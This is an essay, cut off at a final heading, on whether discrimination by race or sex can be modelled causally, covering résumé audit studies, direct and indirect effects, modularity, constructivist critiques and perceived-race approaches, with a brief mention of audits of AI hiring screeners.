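# Protected attributes as aggregates of lower-level features: causal abstraction and counterfactual audits of AI decision systems

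## Counterfactual tests of discrimination and the causal models behind them

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that morality or law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of such an attribute, and most writers take the "because" to be causal. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues state that direct discrimination occurs only if having a protected attribute causes a person to be treated worse. This necessary condition does not specify which attributes deserve protection or what makes the treatment wrong.

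Courts have reasoned in much the same way. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US federal appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted as it did if the worker had been of another race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". The computer scientist Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used that wording to guide the mathematical definition given below. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, point out that this test is at least incomplete as an account of American law, because the federal statute also forbids practices in which race or sex was one motivating factor among several.

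The court's question is counterfactual because it concerns a situation that never occurred, in which the same worker has a different race or sex. A counterfactual test of discrimination tries to answer it by comparing two cases that differ in the protected attribute and in nothing else that matters to the decision. Researchers who study AI systems have formalized this idea as counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's protected attribute had been different.

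### The résumé experiment

Survey data are a poor basis for such a comparison because employers see more than surveys record. If a researcher compares Black and White workers whose recorded skills match, any remaining gap might come from something the employer saw and the researcher did not. Economists therefore turned to experiments. The earlier ones sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. The researchers matched each pair on traits such as height, age, dialect and dress, but two people always differ in other ways. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and could slant their behaviour without meaning to.

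In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés instead of actors. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They adapted the résumés from those of real job seekers, altering them to protect the owners, and sorted them into a higher-quality and a lower-quality pool. Most advertisements received four résumés, two from each pool. Within each pair, they randomly assigned an African-American-sounding name to one résumé and a White-sounding name to the other, so the same résumé went out under both kinds of name over the course of the study.

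Bertrand and Mullainathan's test relied on first names to signal race. They used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to find names that were far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. To check how people perceived each name, they asked 30 respondents in public places around Chicago to classify it as "White", "African-American", "Other" or "Cannot Tell". Most names passed easily, but the researchers dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not identify them as African-American, although the birth records showed that both were distinctively so. They also considered other cues, such as membership of a minority organisation, but rejected them because an affiliation might convey more than race.

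Half of the 4,870 résumés had White names and half had African-American names. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American names. The callback rate for White names was therefore 3.20 percentage points, or 50 percent, higher. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it was nearly the same in both cities. The researchers estimated that a White name increased callbacks by as much as eight more years of experience would. The gap came from a minority of the advertisements. About 8 percent favoured the White names and 3.5 percent favoured the African-American ones, while about 83 percent brought no callbacks for anyone.

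Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else on the résumé can explain the difference. Inferring an effect of race from an effect of names takes a further step. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that, strictly, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds, and that they write of racial differences for ease of exposition. Yet the experiment is interesting only for what it suggests about race, since, as Weinberger (2023) observes in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, nobody ran it to learn about name discrimination.

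Bertrand and Mullainathan used the term "audit study" only for the older experiments with actors. Later writers, including Weinberger, use it for both designs. In this broader sense, an audit study is an experiment that sends decision makers matched cases that differ in a cue to a protected attribute. The cue is whatever feature the auditor changes in order to vary the attribute.

### A causal model of hiring

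To say exactly what such an experiment measures one needs a causal model. This is a set of variables with an equation for each, which says how the variable's value depends on other variables and on chance. A small invented example will do. Let G be an applicant's gender (man or woman), Q whether the applicant holds a useful certificate (1 for yes, 0 for no), and H whether a firm hires the applicant (again 1 or 0). Half of the applicants are men. The probability of holding the certificate depends on G, and the probability of being hired depends on both G and Q:

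| | Hold the certificate | Firm hires, with certificate | Firm hires, without certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Women | 40% | 30% | 10% |

In the equation for the first column, Q is 1 if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.6 for a man or below 0.4 for a woman. The random number is the "noise" in the equation and stands for everything the model leaves out.

An intervention sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant, written do(Q = 1). Intervening differs from observing. Among applicants who already hold the certificate, 60 percent are men, so the firm hires 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 percent of them. If every applicant were given the certificate, only half of the holders would be men, and the firm would hire 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 40 percent. The first figure is two points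 higher because the applicants who already hold the certificate are more often men, whom the firm prefers anyway. Random assignment in an experiment has the same effect as replacing the equation, because the variable no longer depends on its usual causes.

The *total effect* of gender is the difference in hiring rate between do(G = woman) and do(G = man) when the variables that gender affects are allowed to change with it. With G set to man, the firm hires 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 percent. With G set to woman, it hires 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 percent. The total effect of changing G from man to woman is therefore −20 percentage points.

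In this model, gender affects hiring by two routes. It affects who obtains the certificate, which affects hiring, and it also affects hiring when the certificate stays the same. Weinberger describes a model of the same shape for race, in which earlier discrimination may have kept a candidate from gaining qualifications and the present employer may also react to the candidate's race. Only the second route is relevant to whether this employer discriminates directly, and the court's phrase about everything else being the same refers to that route. A *direct effect* is the change in the outcome when one changes the attribute and holds the intermediate variables fixed.

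But fixed at what value? If everyone has the certificate, being a woman costs 20 points. If nobody has it, the cost is 10. Pearl calls each of these a controlled direct effect, because the investigator chooses the level. Pearl's own proposal was the natural direct effect, which leaves each person's intermediate variables at the values they would have had before the change. For a change from man to woman the formula, which holds as long as no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the variables, is

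Σ<sub>q</sub> [E(H | woman, q) − E(H | man, q)] × P(q | man),

where E(H | woman, q) is the hiring rate for women with certificate status q. Here it comes to 0.6 × (30 − 50) + 0.4 × (10 − 20) = −16 points. That is how far men's hiring would fall if the firm handled their applications as though women had sent them.

The *indirect effect* turns this around. The firm goes on treating the applicants as men, but they now hold the certificate as often as women do:

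Σ<sub>q</sub> E(H | man, q) × [P(q | woman) − P(q | man)],

which is 50 × (0.4 − 0.6) + 20 × (0.6 − 0.4) = −6 points.

The direct and indirect effects, −16 and −6, add up to −22, but the total effect is −20. The certificate is worth 30 points to a man in this firm and only 20 to a woman, so the two routes interact. Pearl proved that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, which have no such interactions. In general, the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change, from woman to man. That reverse effect is 20 × 0.2 = 4 points, and −16 − 4 = −20. Subtracting the direct effect from the total therefore does not generally give the indirect effect.

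Bertrand and Mullainathan found a similar interaction in real callback data. Among lower-quality résumés, employers called back 8.50 percent of applicants with White names and 6.19 percent of those with African-American names. Among higher-quality résumés, they called back 10.79 and 6.70 percent. A better résumé added 2.29 percentage points for White names, which was borderline significant, and only about half a point for African-American names, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers ranked résumés by a statistical prediction of callbacks instead of their own judgement, both groups clearly gained from a better résumé, but applicants with White names still gained more.

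If a change of name counts as a change of race, the experiment yields controlled direct effects in the model's terms, because the researchers write the résumés and hold qualifications fixed at a level they choose. The gap is 2.31 points at the lower level and 4.09 at the higher. The headline figure of 3.20 is the average of the two, weighted by the number of résumés at each level, so a different mix of résumés could have produced a different average from the same employers. The figure also excludes the indirect effect that race may have by influencing who has a strong résumé to send.

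### Modularity

Every step of that calculation set gender and the certificate separately. It used hypothetical cases of men treated as women and of men with women's rate of certification. A model permits this only if it is modular, meaning that intervening on one variable does not by itself amount to intervening on another.

Mossé and colleagues identify this requirement with what the philosopher James Woodward calls "independent fixability". Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, gives an exact version called "independent manipulability", which requires that it be possible to set any proper subset of the model's variables to every combination of their values by separate interventions. A combination counts as possible even if the experiment would be unethical or impractical, as long as what the variables are does not rule it out. In the hiring model, the requirement covers, among other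 things, all four pairings of gender and certificate, all of which are possible.

The requirement comes from the definition of a direct effect. Testing whether one variable directly affects another means changing the first while holding the rest of the model fixed. If some other variable must change whenever the first does, the test is impossible, and no amount of data can replace it.

A causal model can be modular even when its variables influence each other. In the example, gender influences certification, but the model is still modular because an intervention can suspend the equation that represents this influence.

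The term "modularity" is sometimes also used for the principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that the equation for one variable carries no information about how other variables are distributed. From here on, it means only independent fixability, which can hold when that principle fails. Suppose the firm chose its hiring rule after studying how many men and how many women hold the certificate. The rule would then carry information about how certificates are distributed, which violates the principle. But one could still give the certificate to any applicant or take it away, so independent fixability would hold. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also define modularity in terms of mechanisms, as the assumption that each cause-and-effect link in a model is a distinct mechanism that one can alter without disturbing the others. The problem they raise, however, already arises with the variables, when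 two of them are not separate things.

### Causes and constituents

The plainest example is a bird trained to peck at red objects of any shade. Mossé and colleagues, who take the example from earlier philosophy, note that a given peck can be explained by the object's being crimson or by its being red. Each explanation belongs to a good causal model, but a problem arises when one model includes both colour variables along with the pecking. Let the coarse variable have the values red and blue, and the fine one the values crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise. Modularity then requires all eight combinations to be possible, but four of them, such as an object that is crimson and blue, cannot exist. Painting an object crimson is already painting it red, so there is no further step that an experimenter could prevent.

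A constituent is a feature that partly makes up an attribute, rather than causing it or being caused by it. For example, a crimson object's redness consists in its being crimson and isn't caused by it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish the two relations by time. A cause comes before its effect, as when a rock flies and then a window breaks, whereas constituents are present at the same time as the thing they make up. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, suitably bonded, make up a water molecule rather than producing one later. Departments, students and an educational mission make up a university in the same way. The two relations are easy to confuse because either can answer a "why" question.

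The same problem had already come up in the philosophy of mind, where some argue that mental states cause nothing because the underlying brain states do all the causing. Woodward (2011) replied in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that such arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed when judging a causal claim. The colour case suggests why this matters. Testing whether redness makes a difference to the bird while holding the exact shade fixed would require an object that changes colour without changing shade.

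Race and gender may consist partly in lower-level features, somewhat as being red consists in being crimson or some other shade. On many accounts of gender as a social status, being a woman consists partly in things like having a certain sort of name, dressing in certain ways and moving through certain institutions. The analogy is loose, because being crimson is enough to make a thing red, while no name is enough to make anyone a woman. Mossé and colleagues claim only that some changes in such features, often several together, amount to a change of gender. If names are part of gender, an auditor who replaces "Andrew" with "Anne" on a résumé has already changed part of the attribute whose effect the name was supposed to reveal. An auditor who keeps the college the same on both résumés may be holding another part of gender fixed, since a reader may picture an applicant from Barnard, a women's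 college, differently from one from Columbia. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that models which treat race and sex as separable causes rest on a conceptual mistake.

Audits of AI systems copy the résumé experiment. The auditor gives the system the same application twice, changing a cue such as the name or the pronouns, and compares the two outputs. These audits share the experiment's difficulty in isolating the attribute being tested. Gaebler and colleagues, who audited large language models as screeners of job applicants in 2024, conceded that it is hard to define what it would mean to change a model's perception of an applicant's race and nothing else. If an attribute is made up of the features around it, it is unclear whether anyone can vary it alone.

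## The view that protected attributes cannot be isolated as causes

Some critics think this difficulty rules out any causal definition of discrimination. The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes this argument about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. She criticizes the "counterfactual causal model" of discrimination, in which race works like a medical treatment given to one of two otherwise identical people.

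Kohler-Hausmann disputes the idea of race behind audit studies, and does not rely on the familiar objection that nobody can change a driver's race at a traffic stop. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man, and audit studies do much the same on paper. She grants that such devices get round the practical problem. But a treatment has to be clearly defined and leave the rest of the person unchanged, and race is not the same thing as a skin tone or a first name, though either of those might meet both conditions.

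Her own view is social constructivism, which, she notes, most academics and judges profess. Constructivists hold that racial categories grew out of slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation, which turned certain physical and cultural traits into markers of status. These markers affect how people interpret everything else about a person, so an employer does not see two applicants with the same record but different markers as otherwise identical. (Kohler-Hausmann makes the same objection to the proposal that audits vary perceived race.) The philosopher Hu (2026) describes the underlying tension in *Racial difference and difference-making*: most scholars define race by a whole pattern of social differences, but the leading accounts of causation define a cause as something that makes a difference when other things are equal.

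### The argument in steps

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to sex and stated it in terms of causal models. Mossé and colleagues, who reject the conclusion, put it into numbered premises. With the intermediate steps written out, it runs:

1. A person suffers discrimination because of an attribute only if the attribute causes the worse treatment.
2. An attribute can be a cause in a causal model only if the model is modular.
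3. Race and sex consist partly in social features, such as names, schooling and choice of career.
4. A model that represents discrimination must contain the attribute together with some of those features.
5. A model that contains an attribute and its constituents as separate variables is not modular.
6. Therefore causal models cannot represent discrimination because of race or sex.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. In the résumé experiment, the researchers changed names and drew a conclusion about race, so a model of the experiment must include both. Similarly, a model must include schooling if we want to hold it fixed when estimating a direct effect.

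The critics reject step 1, at least where "causes" has its causal-model sense, rather than conclude that discrimination is unreal. Others accept step 1 and look for the mistake in a later step. Weinberger denies that the names on résumés have to be constituents of race, and Mossé and colleagues deny that an attribute and its constituents belong in the same model.

Constructivists can also dispute step 3. Mossé and colleagues distinguish a "thin" version of constructivism, on which a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, from a "thick" version, on which it also depends on social facts such as where the person lives and works. On the thin version, society gives race its importance, but a name or a college is not part of anyone's race. The argument needs the thick version. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not try to defend constructivism in full and rely largely on two examples.

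### Catholic status and the Pope

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion because few people think of it as a bodily trait. Suppose a researcher wants to know how being Catholic affects some outcome. The data record whether people believe that the Pope is infallible, whether they believe in the resurrection of Christ and whether they attend Mass on Sundays. The researcher could draw a causal diagram with arrows running from these beliefs and practices to the status "Catholic", or from the status to the beliefs and practices. The choice would normally matter a great deal, because it determines which variables to hold fixed.

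Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject both diagrams because a causal arrow connects two things that exist independently. They cannot see what Catholicism would be without its doctrines, or what the doctrines would mean without the Church. They allow that a person's religion has ordinary causes, such as being raised by Catholic parents, but they count belief in the resurrection as a constituent of being Catholic.

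They then imagine an intervention on worship. In a modular model, one could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday Shabbat service at a temple for every Catholic, and nothing else in the diagram would change except as an effect of the replacement. "Catholic" would still mean what it means today and would keep its connection with papal infallibility, the seven sacraments and infant baptism. They take this to be absurd. They acknowledge that their argument is conditional: if belief in papal infallibility is a constituent of Catholicism, the two are not modular. They leave open whether it is a constituent and how to settle the question.

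### Admission to Berkeley

The second example is standard in teaching causal inference. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44 percent of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35 percent of the women. The gap vanished within departments, and some accepted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often than men to departments with many applicants for each place.

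An example with two hypothetical departments reproduces these totals. The first department accepts 50 percent of its applicants and the second accepts 30 percent, regardless of sex. If 70 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, the university accepts 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 44 percent of the men and 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 30 = 35 percent of the women.

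In Pearl's causal diagram, sex affects admission both directly and through department choice. He equates intentional discrimination with the direct effect. In the invented case, this effect is zero because each department treats men and women alike, and the whole nine-point gap arises through department choice.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the arrow from sex to department. They write that mathematics is "a male-y thing". More men than women apply to study it, and the people who decide admissions associate it with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard such patterns as part of what it is to be a man or a woman in society. If they are right, an analyst who holds department fixed is holding part of sex fixed, and the zero is not the effect of "sex itself".

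In her Phenomenal World essay *Direct Effects* (2020), Hu develops a related objection that does not depend on modularity. Two analysts may agree that race affects wages partly by steering people into different segments of the labour market, yet obtain different direct effects because only one of them includes a person's position in that market as a separate variable. Likewise, in the invented Berkeley figures, the direct effect of being a woman is −9 points without a variable for department and zero with one. Hu says statisticians know this, but she objects that experts in court present the choice of variables as a technical matter, when it depends on what they think race is and which disadvantages they think a decision maker may take as given.

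Algorithms make the choice hard to avoid because they use many factors that correlate with race. Hu (2024) considers when a decision based on such a factor is a decision based on race in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* Hu argues that approaches that begin by sorting the causal effects of race cannot get started, and that answering the question requires a constructivist theory of race.

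Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use a thought experiment about earlobes to argue that sex consists in patterns of this sort. Suppose an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would call for a law against it. Now suppose society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a type suited to the humanities. The same rejection would then be discriminatory. The moral character of the "direct effect" thus depends on the patterns that causal diagrams represent as separate, indirect effects.

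This is a good argument about why some attributes deserve protection, but a weaker one about what those attributes are. A law may protect a species because it is rare, but rarity is not part of any single animal. A court can find out whether a hunter shot a bird because of its species without deciding what makes the species worth protecting. Similarly, patterns across society could be the reason for protecting sex without being part of any one applicant's sex.

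### Changing a person and changing a category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that one can alter a constituent for a single person. For instance, many Catholics reject papal infallibility, and an experimenter could easily tell a decision maker that a candidate is one of them. Their own example is Clara, a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and has not attended Mass since she was six. But they argue that nobody can detach the Pope from Catholicism as a social category, and that he remains "a Catholic-y thing" whatever Clara believes.

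This concession weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. In a model that contains only Catholic status and this one belief, all four combinations are possible, as modularity requires, since even someone outside the Church could hold the belief, however oddly. Race and first names can also vary separately, because some Black applicants are called Greg. Step 5 is therefore too strong. No single constituent determines membership of a social category the way a shade determines a colour, so modularity fails only when a model contains enough constituents. Someone who was never baptised, holds none of the beliefs and takes part in none of the rites could not be a Catholic. With fewer constituents in the model, one can change a person's status while keeping one belief fixed, but only by changing other beliefs and practices that the model omits, and there may be many ways to do that.

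Much of the argument therefore rests on changes to the category itself, and how much those changes matter depends on the causal claim. Money's power is also thoroughly social, since a banknote buys things only because people accept it. Giving one shopper an extra hundred dollars still has a definite effect on what that shopper can buy, whereas giving everyone a million dollars would change what a dollar is worth.

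Audits usually resemble the gift to one shopper. Mossé and colleagues report Kohler-Hausmann's worry that an audit might send out so many résumés from applicants named Jamal that employers across a city came to see the name differently. They reply that experiments are normally too small to do this, although a sweeping policy change might.

The critics are on firmer ground with claims about whole populations, because changing a whole population may also change what the attribute means. Researchers sometimes estimate how much of the racial gap in police killings would remain if Black people had the same distribution of income as White people. In an essay on direct effects, Hu asks why race would influence the police in the same way in such a different society, or even mean the same thing there. The Berkeley calculation can be read as a claim about either an individual or a population. One can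 consider how a department would have treated a particular woman's application if a man had sent it, with mathematics as male as it was. One can also imagine a world in which men and women apply to mathematics at equal rates, where being a woman might mean something else.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that researchers care about Clara only for what her case reveals about general relations. But a causal claim can be general because it covers many applicants and employers, taken one at a time, while the category stays the same. The claims people usually draw from audits are general in this way.

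Part of their argument still holds for single cases. Mossé and colleagues take an example from Hu's paper *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, in which a man and a woman with the same qualifications attend job interviews, both wearing skirts and make-up, and give the same answers. Only gender differs on paper, but the interviewer meets a woman who follows a convention of dress and a man who breaks one. Such a pair is possible, so the model can be modular, but the comparison is a poor test of how the employer ordinarily treats men and women. Weinberger agrees that a test of this sort fails. An extra term in the equation could record that a skirt affects a man's chances differently from a woman's, but it would not settle whether the auditor ought to match the clothes or vary them.

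### The wider dispute over modularity

Doubts about modularity began outside the study of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who used four equations to describe the flow of gas in a carburettor, the device that mixes fuel and air in an engine. The features in each equation also affect the others, so one cannot change a causal relation without changing others. The economist James Heckman made a similar criticism. Pearl replied that a theorist can suppose the change in the mathematics without a physical means of making it, much as one can suppose that a moving object stops without saying what stopped it.

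Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that trying to isolate a socially constituted object turns it into a different object. They compare this to removing one hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion. There is no reason to expect that ion to behave like water.

These exchanges conflate separate problems. In the carburettor, the shared design of the parts ties the *equations* to one another, which is a failure of independent mechanisms but not necessarily of modularity. Pearl's reply covers changes that are impossible only in practice, not combinations that contradict themselves, such as an object that is both crimson and blue. The water example is limited because each hydrogen atom is necessary for a water molecule, whereas Clara would still be a Catholic if she didn't go to Mass.

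Counterfactuals can also be used without interventions. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which leave the model's equations intact and trace a difference in the attribute back to different background conditions. The method does not assume modularity, and the paper offers it as a possible answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. It helps less with the résumé experiment, because a researcher who replaces one name with another is intervening.

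### Royals and Non-Royals

Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the difference between a category and its markers with an imaginary island where everyone is either a Royal or a Non-Royal. Royals wear purple capes, carry sticks, hold the prestigious jobs and set the standards of taste. Non-Royals step into the road when a Royal comes along the sidewalk.

A visiting anthropologist who wants to understand this behaviour could ask whether people would have stayed on the sidewalk if the approaching person had lacked a cape and stick but been otherwise identical. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this is the wrong question. If the person has no cape or stick, the islanders no longer see a Royal, and much more than the person's appearance has changed. The anthropologist has to know what being a Royal means on the island to recognise that stepping aside is a form of debasement and not a way of sharing a narrow path.

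Weinberger accepts that a test with capes cannot explain why Royals are privileged or show whether the custom is wrong. But if a Non-Royal puts on a cape and picks up a stick, and others then step aside, the test has detected unequal treatment of Royals and Non-Royals. Someone unsure whether the islanders treated the two groups differently would want to run this test. Its success does not imply that being a Royal consists in wearing a cape.

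The two are closer than their conclusions suggest. Kohler-Hausmann says that audit studies certainly can produce evidence of discrimination. In her view, they can because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race. The experiment shows a difference in treatment, and this moral belief is why the difference counts as discrimination. Hu makes a similar point in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019). Nobody audits employers for treating applicants named Katie differently from applicants named Claire. Such a gap would be stranger than the one between Greg and Jamal, and more purely irrational, but it would not be racial discrimination.

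These points show that a causal difference is not sufficient for discrimination, but they do not show that it is unnecessary. Weinberger notes that a person's complaint of racial discrimination would be much weaker if they would have been treated similarly as a member of another race. He adds that giving up causal claims about race would severely weaken legal protection. Employers are generally free to reject candidates simply because they dislike them, so the law has to identify the cases in which race made the difference. Weinberger grants that the method fails in some cases, because the causal question no longer has a clear meaning when the list of features that convey race or gender has no clear end.

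### Constitutive diagrams and moral argument

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with constitutive diagrams, which would show how social practices, beliefs and relations make up a category. A diagram of Catholicism would include the Mass and the authority of the Pope, and a diagram of sex would include the association of mathematics with men. One would use these diagrams to work out how a category's meaning would change if some of its constituents changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann take changing such meanings to be the purpose of antidiscrimination law.

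Kohler-Hausmann's earlier article explains how a diagram of this kind could support a charge of discrimination. She treats discrimination as what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "chivalry". She argues that discrimination is an action or practice that acts on or reproduces some aspect of a category in a morally objectionable way. Establishing it requires a constitutive explanation, which explains what something does by what it consists of. For example, a glass breaks when struck because it is fragile, and its molecular structure makes it fragile. Likewise, if a driver says "I got no ticket because I am white", the explanation is what whiteness involves, including a presumption that white people are not criminals. Calling the officer's leniency discriminatory also requires a moral theory of how the police ought to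 treat people.

Hu argues in *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) that moral theory cannot be left until after the causal work is done. Her example is Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. To judge whether an employer treated him fairly, one could compare him with Greg, a White student with the same average at the same school. One could also raise Greg's average to 3.9, to reflect the gap between Black and White students there, or move him to a mostly White school nearby and give him 3.82, to reflect the national gap. Both gaps are equally factual. Hu concludes that people choose among these versions of Greg by deciding what kind of equality they want, and that the causal diagram follows from this decision.

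The proposal is largely undeveloped. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann sketch constitutive diagrams but give no rules for using them to measure an effect. Kohler-Hausmann says her definition contains two "black boxes", one for the account of the categories and one for the moral theory, and she fills neither. She also says she is not offering a new method of detection. Open moral argument has practical drawbacks too. In *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, Hu acknowledges that lawyers like methods that replace a moral dispute with a simpler empirical one because the law must eventually reach a decision. And two people who agreed on what race consists in and how employers ought to behave could still disagree about whether a particular firm calls Jamal back less often than Greg. They would have to compare how the firm responds to the two to find out.

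## The view that tests vary a perception, a part or a signal of the attribute

An auditor can compare how a firm responds to the same application from Jamal and from Greg without changing anybody's race. Several defenders of causal testing build on this fact. They accept that nobody can intervene on race or gender alone, but argue that an audit study doesn't have to, because the researcher instead varies the employer's perception of race, one of the elements that make up race, or a signal by which the employer recognises it.

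### Perceived race as the treatment

Statisticians often define a cause as something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. Race fits this definition badly because nobody can assign it. A person also has a race from birth, so nearly everything else about them comes later and may depend on it. A researcher who matches people on schooling may therefore remove part of the effect under study, an error called post-treatment bias.

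Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, meet both difficulties by moving the treatment from the person judged to the person judging. The treatment is now a perception: an employer takes an applicant to be Black, or takes the same applicant to be White. An experimenter can change what an employer believes about a file, and much of the applicant's life is already settled by the time the employer forms the belief. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, who criticize the proposal, write the effect as

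E[Y<sub>i</sub>(D = Black, X = x) − Y<sub>i</sub>(D = White, X = x)],

where D is the perceived race of candidate i, X stands for the other features in the file, Y is the decision, and E is the average over candidates.

The proposal depends on when the treatment occurs. In *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal* (2010), Greiner places it at the moment when the decision maker first perceives the person's sex or race. The analyst should match on background variables, which were settled before that moment. Matching on intermediate outcomes, which may change afterwards, can hide discrimination. Two critics had objected that education fits neither category, because an employer may value a degree differently on learning that a woman holds it. Greiner replied that they had confused the number of years an applicant spent in education, which is fixed in advance, with the value the employer puts on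 those years, which comes later and is part of the effect. Matching on that value would be like testing whether smoking kills by comparing only smokers and non-smokers with the same rate of lung cancer. Greiner likewise treats the achievements listed in the résumé experiment as fixed, even if employers value them less under an African-American name.

*Causation and Manipulation, V* (Greiner 2006) restricts the approach to cases with a specific decision maker, such as a jury or a firm facing a lawsuit. The effect of a candidate's race on an election falls outside it, because "the public" has no single moment of first perception. Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* adds a moral condition, because starting the analysis at first perception excuses the decision maker for everything that happened earlier. The law usually excuses an employer for discrimination by other people that left some applicants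 with less education. But it might not let a university spend less on women's sport because its women students show less interest, since stereotypes probably shaped that interest.

Weinberger thinks the proposal ties discrimination too closely to one decision maker and one moment. An audit of callbacks can reveal discrimination even if nobody knows how many people sat on the hiring committee. Perceived race also cannot simply replace race in a causal model of hiring, because race in that model also affects qualifications, and the present employer's perception cannot explain why an applicant missed an opportunity years ago.

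The two views also differ over mistakes about race. Suppose an employer rejects a White applicant in the false belief that the applicant is Black. On the perception view, the rejection is an effect of race like any other. Weinberger defends a view on which it is not racial discrimination, because researchers want to model a society in which people usually recognise one another's race correctly. He admits this is controversial. The legal scholars Onwuachi-Willig and Barnes, whom Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, hold that it is racial discrimination, because the wrong lies in acting on racial meanings, whatever the victim's actual category.

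### What a perception of race contains

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main question is what people perceive when they perceive race. They argue that the perception is thick, meaning that someone who sees a person as Black brings a set of associations, expectations and stereotypes to everything else they learn about that person. A thin perception would be no more than a belief about skin colour or ancestry.

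They illustrate the point with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows its members a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. In one version she has a pointed hat and warts, and in the other she has neither. If the hat and warts triggered a single isolated belief, the members would see the same action in both versions. More plausibly, they see a witch casting a spell in the first and a woman waving a branch and talking to herself in the second.

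Hu and Kohler-Hausmann draw on social psychology for evidence about race. They cite Kunda and Thagard (1996) for the finding that people tend to interpret a push as violent if they take the pusher to be Black, and are less likely to if they take the pusher to be White. Conversely, Freeman and colleagues (2011) found that people more often classified a face as White when the person wore high-status clothing, and as Black when the clothing was low-status. Eberhardt and colleagues (2004) describe how thinking of a social group brings certain concepts to mind, and how those concepts bring the group to mind. They suggest that these associations steer attention towards what seems relevant in a scene.

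Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then reinterpret a statistical study of prosecutors, who charged Black and White arrestees at similar rates when the alleged offences, the number of prior arrests and other recorded details were the same. The researchers took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. But a prosecutor who believes that Black people run a higher lifetime risk of arrest may find a record with no prior arrests surprising for a Black arrestee and ordinary for a White one. Similarly, if both arrests took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the location is unexpected only for the White arrestee. Matching the arrestees on a recorded detail therefore makes them differ in how unusual that detail seems. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a gap in charging, or the lack of one, is evidence about discrimination only when combined with a view about how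 prosecutors ought to treat people with the same record.

The perception view can accommodate part of this criticism. The formula subtracts the response to one complete file from the response to another, without requiring the record to mean the same thing in both. If a prosecutor reads the same record differently because of race, that difference is part of the effect, just as the value placed on a degree is in Greiner's example. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose a new notation that treats race and record as a single whole. They compare it to a word, whose effect on a reader is not the effect of its first letter interacting with the rest. An experimenter using this notation would still send out the same two files and subtract the same two numbers. But their argument does undermine the description of the result as the effect of race "alone" on someone who sees two otherwise identical people.

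The clothing experiment is a bigger problem for this view because it shows that other features change the perception that is supposed to be the treatment. In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, the economist Rose (2022) therefore argues that researchers need to measure a "first stage", meaning how far the difference between two people shifts their perceived race. Official records are a poor guide to that shift. Rose cites research by Gaddis in which birth records list roughly 80 percent of children named Bria, and a similar share of those named Tamika, as Black. Yet close to 90 percent of survey respondents associated Tamika with being Black, while fewer than 30 percent associated Bria with being Black. Mothers of children named Bria were nearly four times as likely as mothers of children named Tamika to have some college education, which suggests that respondents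 were partly judging class.

The rest of a résumé can weaken the contrast too. Rose suggests that an Emily and a Latisha who both graduated from Harvard with the highest honours in mathematics may seem less racially different than they would from their names alone. An employer who treats the two alike may be indifferent to race, or may perceive less racial difference between them because of their shared credentials. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the callbacks alone.

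### Race as a bundle of elements

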